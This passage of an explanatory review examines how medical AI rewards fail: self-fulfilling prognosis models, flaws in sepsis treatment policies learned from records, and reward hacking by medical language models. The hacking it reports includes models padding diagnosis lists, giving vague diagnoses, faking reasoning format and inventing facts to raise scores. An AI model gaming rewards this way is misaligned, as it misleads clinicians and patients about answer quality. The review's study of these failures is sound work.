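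van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse this problem mathematically. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. A model predicts from the growth rate of each tumour whether the patient will live for six months, and the hospital treats only those with a good forecast. But fast-growing tumours, which shorten life, also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients it could have helped.

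The numbers in the table are invented, and each group has 100 patients. The last row gives the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the probability that the model gives a more favorable forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
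| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model appears to have improved even though twenty more people die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Suppose a hospital that has treated everyone stops treating whichever of two groups has the worse forecast. If the treatment helps both groups, patients in the untreated group will do worse and the model's AUC will not fall, no matter how accurate the model was beforehand.

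Conversely, a useful model's AUC can fall when doctors use its forecasts to treat the patients at highest risk, for example with drugs that lower cholesterol. If the treatment works, fewer of these patients have the heart attacks the model predicted. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep a harmful model and withdraw a useful one.

In the radiotherapy example, comparing predicted with actual survival would at first reveal the problem, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 30% of those patients survive. If the developers then retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 30%, and the next comparison will no longer reveal the problem. Challen and colleagues worried about this feedback in systems that update frequently.

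Doctors' forecasts give some idea of how common self-fulfilling predictions might be. Many people who reach hospital in a coma after a cardiac arrest die because staff expect a poor recovery and withdraw life support. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 comatose cardiac arrest patients who had died. Of these, 867 had died after life support was withdrawn for this reason, and the rest had died from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued treatment.

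In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. They agreed on a chance of at least 10% for only 18 patients. These are opinions about something nobody can observe, but the timing of the withdrawals is also worrying. Half happened within 76 hours of the arrest, whereas a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

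*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if a mistaken prognosis leads doctors to end treatment and the patient dies, the doctors cannot learn from the mistake. A model trained on records of these deaths would treat each one as evidence that the patient could not have recovered.

Some forecasts of a poor outcome are nevertheless well founded. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 people who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Individual tests sometimes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome. For instance, 5 of 29 patients who later did well lacked normal eye reflexes in the first week. But nobody with at least two bad results within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. The study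 is small, and it left out patients whose doctors withdrew life support early, although their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly.

### Giving the missing harm a weight

The obvious remedy is to add the missing harm to the score. *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) reviews several cancer programs that do this, including one that plans radiotherapy for lung cancer by balancing the effect on the tumour against toxicity. This only works for harms that the designers have thought of and can measure. Two recent ventilator projects show that success also depends on how the designers write the new term in the score.

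In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a program up to one point an hour for keeping seven measurements, such as blood oxygen and heart rate, within safe ranges. When they combined this with a final reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death, the hourly points had almost no influence. The correlation between these points and the value the program assigned to a patient's stay was only 0.04. This is unsurprising, because the 200-point difference between survival and death equalled 200 hours of perfect readings, before discounting.

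The researchers then replaced the survival reward with one based on ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. They also subtracted a point every hour so that the program could not gain reward by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator. The correlation rose to 0.37. The program still favored shorter stays on the ventilator, the project's main aim, about as much as before.

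The new reward also has omissions. Its safe-range score gives half the weight to three measures of oxygen and none to breath size or airway pressure, so lung injury counts only if it affects the other measurements or the ventilator-free days. Yousuf and colleagues also credited patients who die after leaving the ventilator with the days they lived without it. On a 28-day scale, a patient who leaves the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 25 gets 20 days, which is more than the 16 days for a patient who leaves it on day 12 and survives.

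Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, included lung injury more directly. They used driving pressure, an important sign of injury risk that is roughly the difference between the highest and lowest pressure in each breath. Their program earns points when driving pressure falls and loses them when it rises, so the total over a whole stay depends only on the difference between the first and last readings. The program therefore earns the same total, before discounting, for a patient whose driving pressure falls from 20 to 12 in the first two hours as for one who spends five days at 20 and then drops to 12. Scoring the pressure itself at every step would count the five days at 20.

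Yu and colleagues tested their program on 98 simulated patients, with limits on oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak pressure. It met all the limits in 48% of cases, compared with 44% for the clinicians' policy, a difference of about four patients. DeepVent, an earlier type of program, met them all in only 35%, even though its estimated total reward on hospital records was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the clinicians. A program can therefore look better than doctors on hospital records and still break safety limits more often. The 35% doesn't show how often DeepVent put too much pressure on the lungs, because a patient with too little oxygen would also have failed the test.

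Planning further ahead can help when the damage eventually affects something the score measures. Injured lungs take up less oxygen, so even a reward based only on oxygen favors protecting them if the program plans far enough ahead. Yousuf and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, at which a loss five days away counts for 30% of its full value and one 28 days away for about 0.1%. Raising the factor to 0.999 would increase these figures to 89% and 51%. But they warn that a higher discount factor can make estimates from hospital records much less reliable, especially where the records contain few similar cases. Planning further ahead also doesn't discourage harm that never affects the score.

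### Penalties for changing the patient

Amodei and colleagues discussed a more general remedy, which would not require designers to list every possible harm. The program would lose points for any large change it made to its surroundings:

score = task reward − λ × (distance between the resulting state and a baseline state)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes sense for a robot that has to carry a box across a room. Almost everything else in the room should stay as it was, so the penalty protects the vase even if nobody mentioned it.

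Medical treatment is supposed to change the patient, which makes it hard to choose a baseline for penalizing side effects. If the baseline is the patient's condition on admission, the system loses points when the patient recovers. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the result with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. But a patient who can't breathe unaided would die without treatment, so keeping that patient alive would incur one of the largest possible penalties, while giving a drug with no effect would incur none.

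Ordinary care is a more realistic baseline, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the penalties in their glucose experiments. Such penalties let the patient recover as much as patients usually do, but they also preserve whatever is wrong with ordinary care. Before the ventilation trial of 2000, doctors traditionally gave breaths of 10 to 15 millilitres per kilogram. A penalty for departing from that practice would have discouraged a program from discovering that 6 was safer.

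An impact penalty makes more sense for things that the treatment has no reason to change. For example, a program that doses heparin could lose points for delaying the patient's other medicines. Intended and unintended changes inside the body are much harder to separate. Lowering the pressure in a ventilator can protect the lungs but also raise the carbon dioxide in the blood, which doctors may accept up to a point. To penalise only the changes that doctors would reject, designers would have to specify those changes, which would again mean giving each harm a weight.

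## Do treatment policies learned from hospital records exploit flaws in their data?

Designers can avoid choosing a weight for every harm by rewarding a program only when the patient survives. Survival reflects any harm serious enough to kill, so it is close to the true reward. But this reward comes only once per patient, after many decisions, and hospital records contain outcomes only for the treatments that doctors gave. A program that picks the treatments with the highest estimated value will tend to pick ones it has overestimated.

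### How the AI Clinician learned

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can lead to respiratory failure, and high doses of vasopressors can lead to heart problems, according to Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*.

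Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a program called the AI Clinician to choose fluid and vasopressor doses. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes the method in detail. The developers took intensive care records from a Boston hospital, divided each stay into four-hour periods and grouped periods with similar measurements, which gave 750 states. They sorted each type of dose into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. They scored each stay +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

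The counts work as a simulated intensive care unit, in which a program can search for the best policy without treating anyone. The AI Clinician used a method called policy iteration, which repeats two steps. The program works out the value of every state under its current policy, meaning the average final reward of patients who pass through that state. It then switches each state to the action with the highest value:

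value of an action = sum over next states of (probability of reaching that state × value of that state)

The switches change the values of the states, so the program repeats both steps until no switch would raise its estimate.

The estimated value of an action in a given state is less reliable when the data contain few examples of it. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues drew 335,703 four-hour steps from the same hospital database. If doctors had spread their choices evenly, that would give about 18 examples of each of the 25 actions in each of the 750 states. Doctors mostly choose a few actions, so many of the others have far fewer examples.

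Komorowski and colleagues reported that the program's policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors'. Among patients from other hospitals, deaths were lowest where the doctors' doses matched the program's advice. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, presented the program as a possible way to save lives.

### Lucky survivors

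In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies similar to the AI Clinician's on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers took part. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Most of these patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the algorithm assigns aggressive treatment a low value. A dose that doctors hardly ever give these patients can easily look better.

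These numbers, for a single state, are invented:

| | Usual care | Rarely given dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 5 |
| Survived | 200 | 4 |
| Value | −20 | +60 |

The program chooses the rare dose based on only five patients. Suppose the dose is no better than usual care, so each patient has a 40% chance of survival. There would still be a 9% chance that at least four of the five survived. The program also compares many doses. If doctors had tried ten such doses on five patients each, there would be a 60% chance that at least one dose had four or more survivors.

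In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) credit this explanation to Jeter and colleagues, who put more blame on how Komorowski's team had evaluated the policy. Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the program, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. The best policy scored about 40, which corresponds to 30% of patients dying, compared with the 40% who had actually died. Yet when one patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours, the program advised no treatment.

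Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that one hand-picked patient proved nothing about theirs. They also pointed out that they had excluded rarely taken actions from the start. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

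This answer works well for the example above, where only 1% of patients received the rare dose. It works less well for the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, where doctors took the recommended action at most 5% of the time. In a state with 500 patients, 5% is only 25 people. At a true survival rate of 40%, luck would typically move the estimated value of a dose given to 25 patients by about 20 points in either direction. The best-looking of ten equally good doses would then appear about 30 points better than it was.

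Komorowski and colleagues also checked their simulated intensive care unit. Under the doctors' policy, 22.47% of simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of real patients. The match is close, but it tests the simulation on ordinary care, where examples are plentiful, and provides little evidence of its accuracy for doses that doctors seldom gave.

Park and colleagues found a more basic difficulty. They trained 81 models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models whose inputs included the doses doctors gave did hardly any better than models without that information. Perhaps the models used the information poorly. But if doses within the usual range have little measurable effect, most differences a program finds between those doses will come from luck or from differences between the patients.

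### Evaluating a policy that nobody has followed

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of their policy by importance weighting, a common form of off-policy evaluation. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done:

weight = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy gives this dose ÷ probability that doctors give it)

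The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. If the new policy always picks the same dose in a given state, a patient who received a different dose even once has a weight of zero.

If doctors make a treatment decision every four hours, they make 18 in three days. If each decision has a 50% chance of matching the new policy, only about 4 in a million patients (0.5^18) will have treatment that matches it throughout. Among patients who need only four decisions, 1 in 16 will. The estimate of how well the policy works therefore depends on a small number of patients, most of them with short stays.

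Gottesman and colleagues found that, on average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for 3.7 periods on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

Jeter and colleagues' main objection was that a policy can "game the system" by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases, though a small sample also makes the estimate noisy. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis and 720 of them survive, while only 80 of the 200 patients with severe sepsis do. A new policy copies the doctors in every mild case but gives the severe cases a dose that nobody has tried. The severe cases then have zero weight in the estimate.

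| Policy | Survivors out of 1,000 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | 800 | +60 |
| New policy, estimated from matching patients | (720 of the 800 mild cases) | +80 |
| New policy, if the untried dose kills every severe case | 720 | +44 |

In theory, importance weighting requires that doctors sometimes give each dose the new policy would give, and the policy in this example doesn't meet that condition. An extremely rare dose causes a similar problem in practice, because the records may contain no patient who received it when the policy would give it.

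The AI Clinician learned in the simulated intensive care unit rather than by maximising this estimate. But its developers produced 500 candidate policies and chose the one with the highest estimated value, which would have favoured candidates whose estimates left out the hardest cases.

One warning sign in the original results was that a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for this policy counts only the patients who received neither drug, and they were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor on average than doctors gave, and because the doctors' choices were closer to the no-drug policy yet scored lowest.

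The comparison with doctors does not support Komorowski and colleagues' claim that there was "no indication" of a bias towards less sick patients, because the doctors' score is an average over all patients and involves no selection. Higher average doses do not support it either, because they do not show which patients matched the policy from start to finish. The researchers could have supported their claim by reporting how ill the patients with the largest weights were.

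Gottesman and colleagues also found that, in their data, never treating anyone looked best under one common version of importance weighting. Using a simulation built from the records instead, they estimated the value of their learned policy at about 70, even though a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died during a stay of average length.

They also undermined the other main evidence for the AI Clinician, the low death rate among patients whose doctors had followed its advice. When they plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses, deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. But they got similar curves when they replaced the AI's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. The sickest patients receive the largest doses and die most often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to do best when doctors follow it.

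The way researchers group patients into states can change which treatments a learned policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting algorithm. The resulting policies agreed with the original policy on 26% of treatment choices.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) turned such findings into three questions for any study of this kind. Did the program have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients does the estimate really depend on? Will the policy behave as intended with new patients? They concluded that hospital records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

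A policy that assigns probability to several doses keeps more patients in the estimate, because a single disagreement with the doctor no longer reduces a patient's weight to zero. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies this idea by having a language model assign a probability to each treatment on a fixed list. Like the earlier work, the paper describes a tension between copying doctors, which ignores outcomes, and maximising value, which drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

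### What the records leave out

More patients would reduce the role of luck, but they would not remove hidden confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes an example. When doctors and a family agree that a dying patient should have comfort care only, the doctors withdraw vasopressors. By then, the patient's blood lactate is often high, which is a sign of severe illness. The records contain the high lactate, the falling dose and the death, but not the decision to give comfort care only. Doctors therefore appear to respond to high lactate by cutting treatment, whereas the guidelines call for more.

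A program that imitates doctors may copy this pattern. A program that maximises survival may make the opposite mistake and overestimate the danger of reducing vasopressors in recovering patients, because death so often follows withdrawal.

Ren and Liao raised the lactate value in the input to a program that mainly imitates doctors, leaving everything else unchanged. At moderately high levels, the program reduced treatment by about 15%. A second program, which they had trained without access to previous doses and with several other safeguards, increased treatment by about 10%. Yet the first program scored better on standard tests, matching the doctors' doses more closely and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 compared with 63.4). Ren and Liao plausibly attribute the reduction to patients receiving comfort care, but they could not test this by removing those patients and retraining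 the program, because the records did not label comfort care.

Designers can also lose information that is in the records when they group patients into states. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found that if a state mixes patients in shock with healthier ones, the program learns to undertreat. The patients in shock receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment looks harmful. The researchers designed their own states to reduce this bias. Their program still classified 69.9% of doctors' decisions as suboptimal with 99% confidence, but that confidence accounts only for chance variation, not for confounding. It also scored minimal treatment about as high as the doctors' actual treatment, which suggests that some of the bias remained.

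*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a false improvement can look. The study used records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to learn a policy for choosing drugs to prevent further clots. The reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were three months later. At first, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors' by 0.0101 points. This gain was small, equivalent to about 6% of one step on the seven-step disability scale, but it appeared statistically strong (p = 0.0002).

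Rhee then subtracted from the reward whatever a model could predict from the patient's condition before treatment. This prediction is the same whichever drug the doctor chooses, so subtracting it should not change the comparison if the estimates are accurate. But the advantage fell to 0.0025, indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee put this at no more than about 27%. Most of the apparent gain therefore seems to have come from how ill the patients already were.

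### Reward hacking or estimation error?

Overvaluing a rare dose is an estimation error that more examples of that dose would correct. The AI Clinician's reward was survival, which is what doctors and patients want. Hidden confounding is also an estimation error, but more records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Correcting it requires recording the missing fact or running a trial that assigns treatments at random. In the stroke problem, the measure was disability, which patients care about and a randomised trial could also use, although Rhee compares the problem to a badly chosen proxy.

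Exploiting flaws in the evaluation is closer to reward hacking. When designers choose between policies by estimated value, the estimate becomes a proxy reward, and a policy can score well because the estimate leaves out the hardest patients. The case meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking if designers choose such a policy, it does worse than the doctors, and the estimate was a reasonable guide among policies close to ordinary care. Nobody has shown that this happened with the AI Clinician, because nobody knows how patients would have fared under its policy.

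These failures need different remedies, and counting them all as reward hacking, on the grounds that every estimate is a proxy, would obscure the choice between them. Learning methods that are pessimistic about unfamiliar treatments can partly correct the estimated value of a rare dose, but they don't help if the reward itself is wrong. In an example from the 2019 guidelines, a program rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target might do long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

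### Vasopressin and a mixed reward

A prominent recent policy has a reward that is partly of this kind. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of death were lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

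The reward combined deaths in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, an organ failure score and the dose of norepinephrine. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, whether or not it helps the patient survive. The program could therefore increase its reward by starting vasopressin in patients who got no other benefit from it, which might help explain why it recommended the drug for nearly everyone.

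Randomised trials give some support to this suspicion. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses this study as an example, vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the need for other vasopressors, but the evidence that they prevent deaths is weak. The combined relative risk of death is 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The guide calls the benefit in the vasopressin study "above expectations, warranting caution".

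Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that their policy would improve every part of the reward, including survival. But the estimate again relied on importance weighting, and in the held-out patients from the California hospitals, the interval for the overall gain ran from −48 to 129. The link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when they gave every part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. The effect of changing the weights suggests that the choice of reward influenced the result.

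Confounding could also explain the result. The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could account for all of it if the factor was associated with both following the policy and dying, with a relative risk of about 1.46 for each. Their data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly have associations that strong.

### From records to patients

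The AI Clinician's advice did not transfer consistently between hospitals, even in the original study. Jeter and colleagues noted that in the Boston data, patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the program recommended had nearly double the death rate, while in the data from other hospitals the same shortfall made no visible difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test group was much smaller and that doctors still don't know whether restricting fluid does harm. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, later tried the program on emergency department data and reported difficulties in transferring it (*Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, 2025).

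Randomised trials have indirectly tested the AI Clinician's general advice to give more patients a low dose of vasopressor and to use less fluid. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, covers two trials of adequate size in which doctors started vasopressors before they had finished giving fluids. Patients received less fluid early on and reached their blood pressure target sooner, but they were no more likely to survive. These results make a large survival benefit from the AI Clinician's advice less likely, but they do not refute it, because the trials applied one rule to everybody while the AI Clinician adjusts its advice to each patient's state.

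In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "not yet ready for clinical use". Researchers have since retrained it with penalties for unsafe doses and studied how doctors respond to its advice. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes plans to run it in "shadow mode" in two groups of British hospitals, without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. This can reveal software faults and strange advice, but not whether following the advice would save lives.

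The next step is a bedside pilot study to prepare for a large randomised trial. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists the study as not yet recruiting, with a target of 64 participants. The vasopressin policy also lacks a prospective test, although HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that its developers plan to introduce it in clinical settings.

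The AI Clinician pilot excludes patients whose doctors have set a limit on treatment, such as deciding not to give vasopressors. This should keep most comfort-care patients out of the study, but the program may have learned from the records of similar patients.

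## Do medical language models game the rewards they are trained on?

The AI Clinician could learn only from treatments that doctors had already given, whereas a language model can learn from thousands of its own answers to the same medical question. This training requires a way to score the answers, and several research groups have found medical language models that earned high scores without giving better answers.

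### How an answer gets its score

Developers often use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a scorer gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write the answers that beat the group's average. The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

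The simplest scorer is a verifiable reward, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, such as the correct letter in a multiple-choice exam. The program always scores the letter correctly but checks nothing else, so the model can get full marks with poor reasoning or none at all.

Scoring a free-text diagnosis requires recognizing that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. Developers usually use a second language model, called a judge, to compare the answer with a doctor's. The judge may accept an answer vague enough to fit almost any diagnosis.

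A conversation with a patient has no single correct answer, so the judge scores it against a rubric of qualities such as safety, completeness and empathy. The model can then offset a low score on one quality with a high score on another that is easier to fake.

### Points for a tidy answer

Developers also want answers in a fixed format, with the reasoning in one marked block and the final choice in another. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied two ways models break this format on medical exam questions, both of which the earlier Med-RLVR project had also noticed. Sometimes the model uses the reasoning block only to state its choice. When asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes, one model filled the block with a single sentence naming the eye drops it chose. In other cases, the model puts its reasoning outside the block.

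Tarek and Beheshti subtracted a penalty for each behaviour:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × (penalty for announcing the answer) − 0.3 × (penalty for text before the block)

The first penalty applies when the reasoning closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the second when too many words come before the block. The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 exam questions and tested each on 200 similar questions and 200 health questions from a different test. The table shows how often the models broke the format in either of these ways.

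| Model | Similar exam questions | Different health test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 3% | 30% |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 11% | 32% |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 6% | 36% |
| Qwen, before training | 60% | 57% |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 23% | 45% |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 5% | 20% |

Qwen improved greatly, but much of the improvement was probably not a reduction in reward hacking. It broke the format in 60% of its answers before it had received any reward for them. It also got only 10% of the four-option exam questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give an answer in the required form.

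Llama is the better example because its violation rate rose during training. The penalties then lowered the rate from 11% to 6%, or ten fewer answers out of 200. The penalties did not help on the other test, where accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. The same detectors set the penalties and counted the violations, so a model that learned to announce its answer in some unlisted way would appear to have stopped committing violations.

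Llama's accuracy on the exam questions stayed at 41% or 42% throughout. Skipping the reasoning therefore did not make its answers noticeably worse, but it removed the explanation a doctor would need to check them.

A reward for format can also hold back accuracy. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that answers difficult medical questions by searching the web, often dozens of times per question. They first trained it with a reward that added together points for correctness and points for format. The format score rose steadily during training, while correctness fluctuated without improving. The model had learned to force an answer before it reached its text limit, because even a wrong answer could earn the format points.

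This happened even though format made up only a small part of the reward. The advantage formula helps explain why. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard question, all of them wrong, and four earn 0.1 points for format. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the four answers that earned format points have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. A format reward of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the reward's size. Groups with no correct answers are common with hard questions. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, all eight will be wrong 43% of the time.

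Lin and colleagues fixed the problem by giving credit for format only when the answer was correct:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct and well formatted | 1.0 |
| Correct but badly formatted | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0 |

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the model now learns nothing about format. Under this reward, correctness and format improved together. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's score on 140 expert-checked questions from 52.2% to 55.7%, or about five more correct answers.

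The new reward still gives a wrong answer the same score as truthfully reporting that the search found nothing. A model therefore loses no reward by guessing when it is unsure, so training can teach it to guess, which is undesirable in a source of medical advice.

### Diagnoses too vague to be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 959 pathology cases. The model receives the patient's history and a description of how the tissue looks under a microscope. It then lists up to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first, and requests further tests. A larger model checks whether the list includes the correct diagnosis.

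A few training cases were unusual, so models learned to add rare diseases to every list of diagnoses to raise the chance of a match. Models also proposed diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex, or used descriptions so broad that they covered many diseases. The judge tended to favour the broad descriptions.

If the reward is one point for having the correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, an extra guess costs nothing. Hua and colleagues instead made the reward depend on the position i of the correct diagnosis and the length n of the list:

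reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

The number τ controls how sharply the reward falls from one position to the next, and the researchers tried several values of it. In the table, a first list counts as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it. The model gives its final diagnosis after seeing test results, and this counts as correct only if it ranks the right diagnosis first.

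| Reward | Diagnoses on first list | First list correct | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for any match | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| By position, τ = 0.8 | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| By position, τ = 1.5 | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| By position, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 after test results | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

When the reward was one point for any match, the model listed nearly ten diagnoses, the maximum. The position formula shortened the lists, but it only weakly discourages padding. If a list has five diagnoses with the correct one first, adding five rare diseases lowers the reward by about 0.001 when τ is 0.8 and by 0.017 when τ is 1.5.

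Hua and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.3 points for hacking. The judge applies it if a diagnosis contradicts the case or basic medical knowledge. To detect vagueness, the judge also checks the answer against the wrong diagnoses that the doctors considered in the original case. An answer that matches most of these is too broad to be useful. Only 384 of the training cases came with such a list, so the vagueness test could not be used on the other 60%. The figures in the table reflect the position formula and don't show how much the penalty added.

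The quality of the judge matters too. A smaller judge nearly halved the cost of judging but made severe counting errors and incorrect judgements.

For the final evaluation, the researchers used three other language models as judges and asked a human expert to score 50 cases. The expert found the correct diagnosis on 68% of the trained model's first lists and agreed well with the judges overall. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to produce answers that its training judge scored highly. But a first list counts as correct wherever the right diagnosis appears on it, so this measure also rewards padding. On the final diagnosis, which is a stricter test, the model scored 38.2%, compared with 30.1% for a model of the same size trained to imitate worked examples.

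### What a rubric encourages

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to interview simulated patients. After each turn, a judge scores eight qualities: safety, reasoning, accuracy, completeness, information gathering, agreement with expert standards, empathy and humility. If the reward were a plain average of these scores, a warm manner could make up for dangerous advice. A reply that scored zero for safety and full marks for everything else would still earn 0.875 out of 1.

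The researchers prevented this with vetoes. A reply that fails on safety gets −1, and one that fails on reasoning or accuracy gets −0.75, whatever its other scores. But vetoes only set a minimum standard for these three qualities, so a model can still earn empathy points by repeating stock phrases as long as its advice is acceptable.

Empathy was in fact where the model improved most on *MAQuE*, a test based on simulated consultations:

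| | Before training | Trained without scores for each turn | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 43.2 | 63.2 | 93.8 |
| Clarity | 66.0 | 65.0 | 69.8 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 49 | 52 | 60 |

Training on scores for each turn seems to have improved the model's diagnoses as well as its manner. Five people without medical training compared its conversations with those of four other models and ranked it first for empathy. This suggests that patients might like talking to it, but people can also respond well to a stock phrase. Two doctors rated its clinical competence as comparable to that of GPT-5, a much stronger general model.

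Rubrics can also encourage length and hedging. A longer answer has more chances to include something the rubric asks for, and rewarding humility can encourage a model to sound unsure even when the evidence is clear. On *HealthBench*, a set of health conversations scored with rubrics, Lai and colleagues' model gained 13.7 points for completeness and 9.3 for accuracy. This pattern could arise because longer answers earned extra credit or because the model became more thorough.

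A non-medical experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) isolates the effect of rewarding detail. The researchers trained a model to write short biographies, with a reward that combined the number of facts, the share of them that a fact-checking model could confirm, and the quality of the writing. When all three had equal weight, the share of confirmed facts rose from 23% to 49%. When the researchers doubled the weight on the number of facts, the model filled its biographies with invented dates, names and institutions, and the share fell to 11%.

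With the original equal weights, these biographies still scored higher than those the model wrote before training (1.46 compared with 0.96). A developer who watched only the total would have thought the training had worked. A medical rubric that gives points for each relevant fact could create the same incentive unless it also deducts points for false ones.

### Agreeing with the patient

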